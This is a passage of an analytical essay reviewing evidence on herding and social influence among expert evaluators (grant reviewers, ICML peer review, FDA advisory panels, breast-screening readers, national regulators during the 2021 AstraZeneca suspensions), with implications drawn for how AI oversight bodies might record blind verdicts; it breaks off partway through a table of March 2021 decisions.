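For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to review 47 research proposals. Each reviewer first scored a proposal alone. Most then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could revise their own. The researchers chose at random whether these scores were attributed to people in the reviewer's own discipline or another one, and whether they were higher or lower than the reviewer's own. A control group saw no other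 scores. The funders used only the original scores, so the invented ones could not affect who got money.

Reviewers who saw other reviewers' scores, without any explanation for them, changed their own 47% of the time. The discipline attributed to the other reviewers made no significant difference. Women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than the rest. A discussion can therefore shift the result towards the opinions of the most eminent members, even if nobody knows who they are, because the other members change their scores more often.

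Reviewers who had given a very good score lowered it 64% of the time after seeing worse ones, while those who had given a very bad score raised it only 24% of the time after seeing better ones. This may be because a very bad score often rests on a specific flaw, which is still there however much other reviewers liked the work. A very good score may rest partly on not having found a flaw, so a low score from someone else suggests that the reviewer missed one.

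In *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues compared the effects of seeing lower and higher scores in two field experiments with 369 evaluators, 97 projects and 760 evaluator-project pairs. Evaluators again lowered their scores more after seeing harsher ones than they raised them after seeing kinder ones. Those who had seen lower scores also focused more on weaknesses in their explanations. The two papers probably share some data, since the teams overlap and both drew on seven universities, so the second is not a full replication of the first.

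If oversight bodies behave the same way, letting them see each other's verdicts after a blind stage would turn more passes into flags than flags into passes. That might be desirable when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. But the bodies would be adding caution without having decided to, possibly on top of a threshold that already accounts for that difference.

In some settings, good news has more influence than bad. The Living Library's *Social influence bias* summarises a large randomised experiment in which researchers added fake early ratings on a social news website. A fake positive rating made the next user 32% more likely to rate positively and raised final ratings by 25% on average, whereas users who saw a fake negative one tended to correct it. People who rate things for pleasure have little reason to search for flaws, but finding flaws is part of a grant reviewer's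 job, and a safety evaluator's work is much more like the grant reviewer's.

### Does the first speaker sway the discussion?

In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the person who opens a discussion has too much influence on its result. Older studies of group discussion suggested this, because the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the members' initial opinions did. But in some of those studies the first speakers had chosen to speak first, and such people may be more forceful in general.

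The trial took place at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020 and covered 1,544 papers on which reviewers disagreed. All reviewers had already submitted independent reviews. For 755 papers, chosen at random, the researchers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable to contribute. For the other 789 they reversed the order. They didn't tell the reviewers, or the senior scientists who managed the discussions, that an experiment was under way.

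The requests worked fairly well. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. Openers' initial scores for the paper averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6.

The conference then accepted 21% of the papers with a favourable opener and 25% of those with an unfavourable one, the opposite of what we would expect if the first speaker swayed the others. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.122), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances with a favourable opener to 1 point more. Since the requests changed the opener in fewer than half of the discussions, the true advantage of a favourable opener could be somewhat larger than 1 point, perhaps 2 or 3, but a large effect is very unlikely.

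Reviewers influenced each other. The spread of scores on a paper shrank by about a fifth during the discussion, and even the reviewers who spoke first moved towards the average of the initial scores. But the average score hardly changed in either group, so scores converged towards the middle regardless of who spoke first.

The result is encouraging for bodies that record blind verdicts before discussing them. Every reviewer had formed an opinion before the discussion opened and could read the others' reviews, so the opener had little new to reveal. The trial did not test what happens when the first verdict reaches people who are still undecided, which is how a cascade starts. Stelmakh and colleagues also note that influence might take a form they did not test for, such as an opener with a middling opinion setting the tone.

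Reviewers can agree more after a discussion without becoming more accurate. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Hofer and others in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them. If it had brought each pair closer to the right answer, the pairs should also have moved closer to each other. Two groups of oversight bodies could each reach a consensus on the same model and still contradict each other.

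### From participants to institutions

The urn experiments are precise because they settle in advance what institutions argue about. Participants know how reliable each ball is, and each ball is an independent draw. A wrong guess costs the same whichever urn is the right one (90 cents in the experiment by Goeree and colleagues). Because the payments are equal, these experiments can't show whether people who consider a missed danger much worse than a false alarm would be cautious enough or too cautious.

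Participants who lose 90 cents are a poor guide to how staff would behave when they could lose access to a developer's next model. Higher stakes might make staff check more carefully whether the earlier verdicts were independent, or might make them more afraid to dissent alone.

Anonymity removed another pressure on the medical reviewers, who saw scores without names and would never be asked why they had disagreed. An institute knows whose verdict it is contradicting and will have to work with that body again. This could push it toward or away from agreement. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *The Wisdom Of Others* that copying makes people look unsure of their own abilities, so a wish to look competent could lead them to rely on their own evidence. Hung and Plott's payments for matching the majority had the opposite effect, and a national institute may face both pressures.

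The peer-review trials use real experts and real material, but nobody knows which proposals deserved funding. The trials can therefore measure how far and in which direction reviewers changed their judgments, but not whether they were right to change them. All of these studies also examine individual judges, whereas an institute reaches its verdict through meetings between technical staff, managers and sometimes officials, who may have disagreed among themselves long before they heard another country's decision.

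## The FDA's change from sequential to simultaneous voting

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices, and in difficult cases it first asks a panel of outside experts for advice. In August 2007 it told these panels to vote simultaneously instead of in turn. The FDA publishes a full transcript of each meeting, so researchers can see what the experts said, how they voted and in what order. The change is therefore the closest thing to a real-world experiment comparing sequential and simultaneous verdicts, though a flawed one.

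### How the panels voted before 2007

The drug panels described in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) normally had 11 members who served for four years, and the FDA could add specialists for a single meeting. After company and FDA staff presented the evidence, the members discussed it and then voted on questions the FDA had written, such as whether the agency should approve the drug.

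These votes do not bind the FDA, but according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, the agency follows a panel's majority 82% of the time and a unanimous panel 97% of the time. If a panel is unanimous because its members copied each other, that could therefore affect which drugs reach patients.

Under the old procedure, members voted aloud around the table, often adding a comment. Some clearly felt the effect of the voting order. In 2001 the last member to vote remarked that the count was already five to two, so his vote couldn't change the result. At a 2003 meeting on Ariflo, a lung drug, one member answered "maybe" and asked to pass to hear the others first. On another question that day, a member thought everyone should be answering no, but voted yes, with conditions, "to go along with what I have heard here so far".

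### The FDA's reasons for the change

The FDA was under pressure at the time. In 2004 the drug company Merck had withdrawn its painkiller Vioxx over safety concerns, and critics accused the FDA and its advisers of being too close to the drug industry. Urfalino and Costa report that the panels' many unanimous votes and large majorities had added to suspicions that members were conforming.

The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives the risk of "momentum" as a main reason for the change. Early votes might sway later ones, perhaps subconsciously, especially if the early votes were nearly identical. The document cites Banerjee's herding model and Callander's work on bandwagons. It adds that a passionate audience could increase the pressure, and that comments made during the vote could influence members who had not yet voted or change what the question meant.

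The FDA decided against secret ballots because it wanted the public to know which expert held which opinion. Members now vote simultaneously. They originally raised their hands and later switched to pressing buttons. Their names and votes then go on the record, and they can explain their choices.

### Detecting herding from the order of votes

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 yes-or-no votes on 813 questions about new drugs, from 1996 to August 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48% of the 375 questions they voted on in turn and 29% of the 438 they voted on simultaneously. Members voting in turn were also about six percentage points more likely to match the previous person's vote, after adjustment for differences between questions and between members.

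These figures alone don't prove that members followed each other, because the drugs might have become more contentious after 2007, so Newham and Midjord also used the order of the votes. Suppose nine members vote yes and one votes no. If they vote independently, the no is equally likely to come from any position, but if some follow earlier votes, the no is more likely to come early, before a majority has formed. Seating determined the order, and members usually changed seats between meetings, so the same person voted early on some questions and late on others.

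In the model, an "expressive" member relies only on her own assessment, while a "herd" member also considers the earlier votes. Each assessment is a number, and higher numbers favour yes. The average member votes yes only if she is at least 58% sure that yes is right, so she regards a wrong yes as about 1.4 times as bad as a wrong no.

Under the model's formula, a member who starts from even odds votes yes if her assessment is above 0.56. If earlier votes have raised a herd member's belief in yes to 80%, she votes yes if her assessment is above 0.31. With an assessment of 0.4, she would vote no on her own but yes after hearing the others, which Newham and Midjord call a herd vote.

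They estimate that about half of the members were willing to follow earlier votes in this way, but that only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning votes that would have been different without that influence. The average question drew about 13 votes, so roughly one vote per question changed. One vote seldom changes the majority in a group that size, but it can easily make a near-unanimous result unanimous.

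In simulations with the model, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25% when yes and no were equally likely to be right at the start, and from 28.5% to 42.6% when yes was 80% likely to be right. These increases are not far below the 19-point gap in the real votes, but they aren't independent evidence for the model, because Newham and Midjord fitted it to those same votes.

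In the model, herding stops short of a full cascade because about half of the members ignore the earlier votes. Each yes vote therefore adds some information, even late in a long run of them.

Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones. The model classifies 55% of them as herd members, compared with 38% of regular members and 32% of patient representatives. Members attending for the first time were also more likely to vote with the majority of those who had already voted. Education and gender made little difference.

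In the simulations, panels reached the right conclusion more often when they voted simultaneously. Newham and Midjord attribute this to rare cases where a herd formed around the wrong answer. The advantage was larger when members had poor information, and when herd members took every earlier vote at face value, as Eyster and Rabin's naive judges do. Newham and Midjord didn't check the votes against what later happened to the drugs, so this result comes entirely from the model.

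### A change in the discussion before the vote

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, offers a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. It covers 1,091 questions from 563 meetings on drugs and devices between 1999 and 2016. Unanimity fell from about 45% to 26% after the change, or from 44.5% to 32.1% when adjusted for differences between meetings.

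The models the FDA cited include no discussion before the vote, whereas panel members talk for hours. A member who expects to hear other votes before her own can stay fairly passive in the discussion, because she will learn what her colleagues think from their votes. If everyone votes at once, she has more reason to question her colleagues beforehand.

To test this idea, the researchers used software that represents words as points in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. They measured how widely the words from each meeting were spread. After 2007, the spread grew by about 3.3% per dimension on average, and the researchers interpret this as more varied discussion. The share of questions that named a fellow member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members' speaking time became more equal.

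Meetings with more varied discussion were less likely to end in unanimous votes. By the study's estimate, this variety accounts for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. The remaining effect of the voting rule is −0.25 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.70 to 0.20. That interval includes both zero and −0.53, the study's estimate of the rule's whole effect, so the data are compatible with anything from no herding to a lot of it.

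The link between discussion and unanimity may not be causal either. A drug with complicated risks gives members more to discuss and more to disagree about. The study adjusts for several features of the products and panels, but it can't directly measure how difficult each decision was.

### What happened to the recommended drugs

The same study also examined 215 new drugs that a panel had recommended and the FDA had approved. It counted later withdrawals for safety or efficacy reasons and later boxed warnings, the most serious warnings the FDA puts on drug labels.

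| Later event | Panel voted in turn | Panel voted simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning, for drugs approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning, for drugs approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The panels didn't achieve this by becoming stricter. They recommended 72% of drugs after the change and 67% before it.

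The withdrawals are too few to be convincing. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The older drugs had also been on the market longer, so there was more time for problems to emerge. When the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. The estimate for stronger warnings was in the opposite direction, though it was extremely imprecise.

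The fall in first boxed warnings is large, but it may have causes other than better voting. The numbers in the table imply that 53% of the later drugs had a boxed warning at approval, compared with 39% of the earlier ones. Perhaps the panels got better at spotting risks before approval, or perhaps the FDA became more willing to issue warnings at that stage, which would leave fewer to add later whatever the panels did.

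The study also can't count good drugs that panels wrongly rejected, because such drugs rarely reach the market. The evidence that simultaneous voting improved recommendations is therefore encouraging but weak.

### Whether both explanations can hold

In Newham and Midjord's explanation, members influence each other during the few minutes of voting, while in the other, the voting rule changes how members behave in the hours before the vote. Both effects could easily occur in the same meeting.

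If simultaneous voting stopped members from copying earlier votes and also brought out more disagreement in the discussion, Newham and Midjord probably overestimated the herding. They used the simultaneous votes to estimate how accurate members' assessments are and how often members agree without influence. More disagreement in the discussion would have made panels agree less after 2007 even if nobody had ever copied a vote. Their model could then count some of the earlier agreement as herding.

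The order of the votes gives some protection against this mistake, because a livelier discussion would not obviously make dissent come earlier or later in the round. But the simplest evidence from the order is weak. Newham and Midjord found that, with each later seat, the chance of matching the previous vote rose by about 0.4 percentage points more under sequential voting than under simultaneous voting, and this difference was only marginally significant. They found no clear effect of this kind for agreement with the majority so far. Some herding seems likely, but the 9% figure depends heavily on the model.

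### Votes with conditions attached

Urfalino and Costa argue that the end of voting aloud mattered more than the end of voting in turn. They compared 38 votes from January 2005 to July 2007 with 83 votes from then until the end of 2009. The share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36%, which could easily be chance with so few votes. The share with a majority of at least 75%, including unanimous votes, hardly changed (69% before and 71% after).

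They also looked for members who changed their votes during the round. This happened in four meetings, where the members were responding to comments or renewed discussion, not simply to the earlier votes. But as Urfalino and Costa acknowledge, the transcripts would not show whether a member had meant to vote no and said yes after hearing the others.

Voting aloud also let members attach conditions, which made the totals hard to interpret. In February 2005 a panel voted 17 to 15 in favour of letting Vioxx back on the market. Four of the yes votes came with restrictions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Urfalino and Costa therefore count 13 votes for the proposal as written, 15 against and 4 for something else. A count of AI oversight bodies' verdicts could be misleading in a similar way if some bodies pass a model only on condition that the developer adds safeguards.

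After the change, abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4.1%, perhaps because reluctant members could no longer qualify a yes vote. The *Management Science* study counts a vote as unanimous only if nobody abstains, so some of the fall in unanimity it reports may come from the extra abstentions. They can't be the main cause, though, because Newham and Midjord found a similar fall using only yes and no votes.

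### Later speakers dissent more often

Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, report a finding that fits the herding account badly. In meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005, members whose seats made them speak later in the discussion were more likely to end up in the minority, both when the panel voted sequentially (p = 0.0058) and when it voted simultaneously (p = 0.045). In the sequential meetings, members who voted later were also more often in the minority (p = 0.018).

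Herding should have the opposite effect, since late voters have the most votes to follow. In the five-body example, the last body is never in the minority.

Part of the explanation may be that Broniatowski and Magee included only meetings with at least one dissenter. If every later voter followed the earlier ones, the vote was unanimous and the meeting isn't in their data. But this doesn't explain why dissenters in the included meetings tended to come late. A late voter may feel free to dissent once the result is settled, but that can't be the reason in simultaneous votes.

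A more plausible explanation for both kinds of meeting is that early speakers persuade colleagues during the discussion and so end up in the majority more often. Broniatowski suggests something similar in MIT News' *New paper examines how seating of FDA advisory committee members might impact their votes*, noting that someone has to speak first and will probably have some influence. A simultaneous vote at the end of the day would come too late to prevent this.

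The evidence for such an effect is mixed. In their peer-review trial, Stelmakh and colleagues found no sign that reviewers who opened the discussion swayed decisions toward their own view, but all the reviewers had recorded their opinions beforehand. Staff also don't assign seats on FDA panels at random, so the members at the end of the table may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Device panels after 2010

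One study of device panels seems to contradict the others. Gibbs and Gibbs (2018), in *PMA Advisory Panels*, compared 37 panels held before the voting procedure changed in May 2010 with 52 held afterward. The average share of yes votes rose from 71% to 80%, although they had expected simultaneous voting to split panels more evenly. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

The FDA's change is a poor test of sequential voting, because many of the earlier panels had probably stopped using it. The FDA's *Summary of Changes to CDRH’s Advisory Committee Process* (2010) describes the reform as a move from a simultaneous show of hands to electronic ballots. On the same date, the FDA replaced a single question about whether to approve a device with separate questions about its safety, its effectiveness and whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Gibbs and Gibbs add that the FDA may have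 started sending stronger applications to the panels.

The average share of yes votes is also a misleading measure of division. An average of 71% could come from panels that were all split, or from unanimous panels, 71% of which voted yes. The spread between panels helps to distinguish these cases, and it was wider before the change. Gibbs and Gibbs report averages and standard deviations, which allow an estimate of how often two randomly chosen votes on the same panel would differ.

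| Question | Average share of yes votes | Standard deviation | Chance that two votes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the device (before) | 71% | 34 points | about 18% |
| Is it safe? (after) | 86% | 21 points | about 15% |
| Is it effective? (after) | 78% | 26 points | about 21% |
| Do benefits outweigh risks? (after) | 75% | 27 points | about 23% |

The question about benefits and risks most resembles the old approval question, and panels were somewhat more divided on it. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but these figures don't rule out a rise in division.

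### What else changed around 2007

All these studies compare votes before and after the reform, without a control group. The drop in unanimity is well documented, although the studies partly count the same meetings. It is harder to tell how much of the drop the new voting order caused, because the FDA changed several other things at about the same time.

The most difficult of these changes to account for is in the voting guidance itself. The FDA recommended simultaneous votes, but it also told chairs to encourage a robust discussion and ask all members for their views before the vote. Discussions may therefore have become more varied because chairs followed this instruction, not because members knew they would vote simultaneously. Comparing meetings before and after the guidance cannot separate the effects of the two recommendations, because the FDA issued them in the same document.

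The FDA also tightened its rules on members with financial ties to drug companies. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, by Cooper and Golec, links an Act of Congress that effectively excluded such members to a sharp drop in the panels' average expertise. Less expert members would probably make more errors, which would reduce agreement even if members had never followed each other's votes.

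The *Management Science* study handles this problem fairly well. Its results hold when the researchers adjust for conflicts of interest, look only at the three years on either side of the change, or compare meetings with the same chair. They also hold for panels where at least three-quarters of the members served both before and after the change.

The study treats every meeting before August 2007 as sequential, but Broniatowski and Magee's data show that a device panel had already voted simultaneously at some meetings by 2005. Some panels also did not switch promptly, according to *Stand Up and Be Counted* in the trade publication RPM Report. Mixing the two procedures within the periods being compared would usually make the effect of the change look smaller than it was.

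### From one panel to separate institutes

Panel members read the same dossier and hear the same discussion, so their private evidence is mostly their own interpretation of that material, which depends partly on their training. *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making*, which covers 37 device-panel meetings, found that members from similar medical specialties tended to use similar language and vote alike.

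Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, go further and model FDA panel members as having no private evidence. In their model, members all hear the same answers from company and FDA staff, so a cascade has no hidden evidence to suppress. Members disagree because they start with different beliefs or weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. Canen and Iaryczower estimate that less discussion time would generally make the panels' recommendations much less accurate.

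AI oversight bodies run separate tests, so they can lose more evidence than an FDA panel does when one member follows the others. The panel loses only that member's reading of a file that everyone can still consult. An institute that follows another's verdict and never publishes its own results may be withholding the only evidence of a dangerous capability.

Institutes could follow each other more or less often than panel members did. Staff who have spent weeks testing a model may trust their results more than a doctor trusts an impression formed in one day. But panel members have already heard their colleagues' arguments when they vote, so they learn relatively little from each other's votes. An institute may learn much more from the verdict of another institute it has had no contact with. The estimate that 9% of votes were herd votes therefore can't be applied to institutes. The finding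 about temporary and first-time members is easier to apply, since a new institute may also be unsure of its own judgment.

FDA panel members discuss the evidence before they vote blind, whereas institutes using a blind first stage would record their verdicts before any discussion. This would protect the institutes from persuasive early speakers as well as from earlier verdicts, but it would postpone to a second round the questioning that may have improved the FDA's panels.

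## Breast-screening records with blinded and unblinded second readers

The FDA's transcripts record how panel members voted but seldom whether they were right. Breast-screening records are better evidence of accuracy, because biopsies and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. In many European programmes, two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests (equivalent to a flag) or give her the all-clear (equivalent to a pass).

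Both readers look at the same images and answer the same question. Some centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision and others hide it, so researchers can compare second readers under the two conditions. Two readers are too few to form a long cascade, but researchers can use the records to test its first step, in which the second reader follows the first.

Programmes also differ in how they handle disagreement between readers. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) explain that recalling every woman whom either reader flags produces more false alarms. Many programmes therefore use arbitration by a third reader or ask the first two to reach a consensus.

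### Second readers copied alarms but not all-clears

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English centres. For 34.2% of the women, the second reader was blind to the first reader's decision because the software showed only the word "Entered". When the readers disagreed, a third reader or a small group decided.

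The table gives the study's estimates for a woman of average age at her first screening.

| First reader's decision | Blinded second reader recalls her | Unblinded second reader recalls her |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| All-clear | 2.33% | 2.32% |

The raw counts for all women show the same pattern. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second reader agreed 61.4% of the time if blinded and 67.0% if not. The study's totals imply that when the first reader gave the all-clear, second readers recalled 1.7% of women whether or not they were blinded.

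Radiologists have called this kind of copying "alliterative error" since 1967. It matters in the English system because a copied recall looks like real agreement and usually skips arbitration. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show what the copying hides. It covers 401,682 women from the same trial whose readers had worked blind, and counts cancers found at that screening, before the next one or at the next one.

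| Decisions of the two blinded readers | Women | Had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Both recalled | 12,667 | 25.7% |
| Only the second recalled | 6,366 | 6.6% |
| Only the first recalled | 7,896 | 3.3% |
| Neither recalled | 374,753 | 0.8% |

If the second reader copies the first reader's recall, a woman with a 3% chance of cancer is put in the same category as women with a 26% chance. The extra agreement in the unblinded group involves about 2,200 women, or 3 in every 1,000 screened.

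### Fewer false alarms, but no clear gain in cancers found

The final results after arbitration differed less than the second readers' decisions did. In the table, the recall rate is the share of all women whom the programme called back, and the detection rate is the share of all women in whom it then found cancer. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who had cancer. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that led to a recall, out of all those found at screening or within the next three years.

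| Result after arbitration | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancer detection rate | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |

False alarms were less common when the second reader was blinded, at about 31 per 1,000 women instead of 33. The differences in recall rate and positive predictive value are very unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the small differences in detection and sensitivity.

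We would expect this if second readers copied only alarms. Blinding can prevent the unnecessary recalls that copied alarms cause. The English readers didn't seem to copy all-clears, which would have caused cancers to be missed, so blinding could prevent few missed cancers.

### How well the threshold model fits

The English pattern resembles the earlier example in which a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and one flag starts a cascade but one pass does not. Most readers presumably consider a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary recall. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* cites research showing that people tend to avoid the worse of two possible mistakes. That tendency alone can't explain the English result, because it should affect blinded and unblinded readers equally.

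The model greatly overstates how often a second reader follows an alarm. In the example, the second body copies every flag, but unblinded readers rejected a third of the first readers' recalls, and seeing the recall changed only about one decision in twenty. Rejecting a colleague's recall can be reasonable, because only 3.3% of the women recalled by the first reader alone had cancer. Recalling all of them makes sense only if missing a cancer is at least 29 times as bad as recalling a woman unnecessarily.

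The fit is worse for all-clears, which should have had some influence on second readers even without starting a cascade. In the blinded English group, about 1.1% of all the women had cancer, compared with only about 0.3% of those the first reader had cleared. A second reader who knows about the all-clear should therefore require evidence almost four times as strong before recalling the woman. Unblinded readers don't seem to have made this adjustment.

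A recall may influence the second reader more than an all-clear because it suggests there is something specific to find, so she looks again and is sometimes convinced. The medical reviewers in the experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues also responded more to criticism than to praise. Second readers may also disregard an all-clear because they believe their job is to catch what the first reader missed.

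### Did blinding cause the differences?

The English centres chose for themselves whether to blind their second readers. Cooper and colleagues classified 14 centres as blinded, 23 as not blinded and 6 as mixed. The blinded centres may have had more experienced readers or served different populations.

The first readers' behaviour suggests that some such difference existed. They recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader was blinded and 5.35% when not, even though they always decided before the second reader did. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may also behave differently if they know a colleague will see their decision, or that practice in independent reading may improve everyone's judgment.

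By a rough calculation, both readers recalled about 31 women per 1,000 in the blinded group and 36 in the unblinded group. The first readers' higher recall rate accounts for about a third of that gap, and the second readers' greater willingness to agree accounts for the rest.

The evidence that unblinded second readers copied first readers is fairly strong despite the confounding. If second readers at the unblinded centres had just been generally more inclined to recall women, they should also have recalled more women whom the first reader had cleared. The evidence that blinding reduced false alarms is weaker, because the final recall rate also depends on the first readers and the arbiters.

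The six mixed centres allow a better comparison because each used both methods. Among their 179,573 women, blinding was associated with 12% lower odds of recall (95% credible interval 7% to 17%), similar to the result in the full data, and again with no clear change in cancers found. This makes differences between centres a less likely explanation, but blinding wasn't randomised. The first reader chose whether the second would be blinded, and the second could change the setting. A centre also counted as mixed even if it used its less common method for only 5% of mammograms.

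### The Dutch programme recalled every woman the readers disagreed on

Cooper and colleagues compare their results with a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and others, which covered 87,487 mammograms from 2009 to 2011. In the Dutch study, either reader alone could recall a woman for further tests. The readers switched between blinded and unblinded reading each month, so differences between centres are less of a concern.

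Blinding raised the programme's sensitivity from 76% to 83% and its false alarms from 2.2% of women to 2.6%. In England, however, sensitivity hardly differed and false alarms were less common with blinding.

Second readers copying the first reader's recalls can't explain the Dutch result, because the first reader's recall sent the woman for tests whether or not the second reader agreed. Unless the first readers changed their own habits from month to month, the second readers must have recalled fewer women when they could see the first reader's all-clear. The Dutch second readers therefore probably copied all-clears, unlike the English readers.

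The difference may come from what happens when only one reader recalls a woman. An English reader who contradicts an all-clear knows that an arbiter will check her decision. A Dutch reader who does the same sends the woman to a hospital on her own judgment, so she may hesitate more. Nobody tested this explanation, but if it is right, an oversight body might be more willing to flag a model that others have passed if the flag led to a review rather than directly to a delayed release.

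The Dutch team also estimated what arbitration would have done. A third radiologist looked back at the mammograms on which the readers had disagreed and decided whether to recall each woman. The estimates cover 84,927 of the mammograms.

| Procedure | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded, every disagreement recalled | 3.4% | 7.5 | 83.2% | 22.3% |
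| Not blinded, every disagreement recalled | 2.8% | 6.6 | 76.0% | 23.2% |
| Blinded, with arbitration | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| Not blinded, with arbitration | 2.3% | 6.3 | 72.7% | 27.5% |

Blinding the second reader increases the number of real disagreements, and what the programme gains depends on how it handles them. If the programme recalls every woman the readers disagree on, blinding leads to more cancers found but also more false alarms. Arbitration removes many false alarms, along with much of the gain in cancers found. Blinded reading with arbitration was as sensitive as unblinded reading without it, and led to about a fifth fewer women being recalled.

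The arbitration figures are less reliable than the others because the third radiologist's decisions had no consequences for patients. The Dutch team also didn't test whether the two arbitrated procedures differed by more than chance.

Neither rule is best in general. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 later Dutch mammograms, all read blind and without arbitration. The second reader's additional recalls found 82 more cancers but caused 530 more false alarms, about 6.5 for each extra cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

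### Who gave the first opinion

Second readers seem to take more notice of experienced colleagues. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland. Second readers started blind but could choose to see the first reader's opinion. They agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced.

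Agreement was higher when the first reader was experienced, but lower when the second reader was. If experienced readers were easier to agree with because they are right more often, agreement should have been higher in both cases. In the earlier example with three unequal bodies, the weaker ones likewise follow the strongest if it goes first.

de Vries and colleagues found no link between a pair's level of agreement and the number of cancers it found. They had only 11 readers, though, and no record of when a second reader looked at the first opinion, so they couldn't rule out harm. They suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers in order to learn. The same might suit a new safety institute, as long as nobody counts its verdicts as independent.

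In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists mammograms from 220 women, with a first opinion from either a colleague or an AI system. The radiologists corrected about half of the false alarms in those opinions but only 20 of the 52 missed cancers. The experiment had no blinded group for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors they copied and how many they would have made anyway.

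The odds that the radiologists corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This may be because many of the AI's false alarms were harmless calcium deposits, which radiologists may find easy to recognise. Distrust of the AI may not be the main reason, because the researchers hid the source of the opinion half the time. But telling the radiologists the source raised the odds of a correct final decision by 58%, with the accuracy of the first opinion held constant.

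### Mistakes that come from the image

Blinded readers still make many of the same mistakes, because they see the same image. In the data of Quinn and colleagues, 1,279 women at their first screening had cancer by the study's broad definition, and both readers cleared 461 of them. If the readers' errors had been independent, both would have cleared about 217.

The two readers' false alarms coincided even more. At a first screening, both readers recalled the same 4,492 women who had no cancer, more than seven times the 608 expected by chance. Some harmless lumps and shadows presumably look suspicious to almost any reader.

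Two readers who are blinded to each other may also have seen the same earlier opinion. In the programme that Coolen and colleagues studied, the radiographer who took the images noted whether she would recall the woman. Both radiologists could see her note, although neither could see the other's verdict.

Some cancers don't show on a mammogram. *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics* covers 476 British cancers diagnosed between screenings. Reviewers who went back to the earlier mammograms could see no sign of the cancer in 41% of cases. A third or fourth blinded reader would have missed these too, and only a different kind of test could have found them.

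## Regulators deciding in turn on vaccines, aircraft and chatbots

National regulators often have to act on a product before anyone knows whether it is dangerous, whereas breast-screening programmes can check a recall against a biopsy. Regulators can also see what other countries have already done. They were in this position with AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and the chatbots ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025.

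The clearest sign of a cascade would be a later regulator setting aside its own contrary evidence to follow earlier decisions. If every regulator reacted to the same news, or was simply cautious, their agreement would hide much less contrary evidence. The most useful records therefore show what a regulator thought just before another one acted.

### The AstraZeneca suspensions

On 8 March 2021 Austria suspended one batch of the vaccine after a 49-year-old nurse died of severe blood clotting. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that other countries followed and that Denmark, Norway and Iceland stopped using the vaccine altogether three days later. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, continued to support it.

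| March 2021 | Authority | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Austria | suspends one batch | a death after vaccination |
| 11 | Denmark, Norway, Iceland | suspend all use | reports of blood clots |
| 11 | Italy | bans a different batch | serious adverse events, as a precaution |
| 11 | Germany | continues | no evidence that the vaccine caused the Danish death |
| 14 | Italy | continues with other batches | alarm "not justified" |
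| 15 | Germany | suspends all use | new German cases of a rare clot |
| 15 | Italy | suspends all use | in line with other countries, until the EMA rules |

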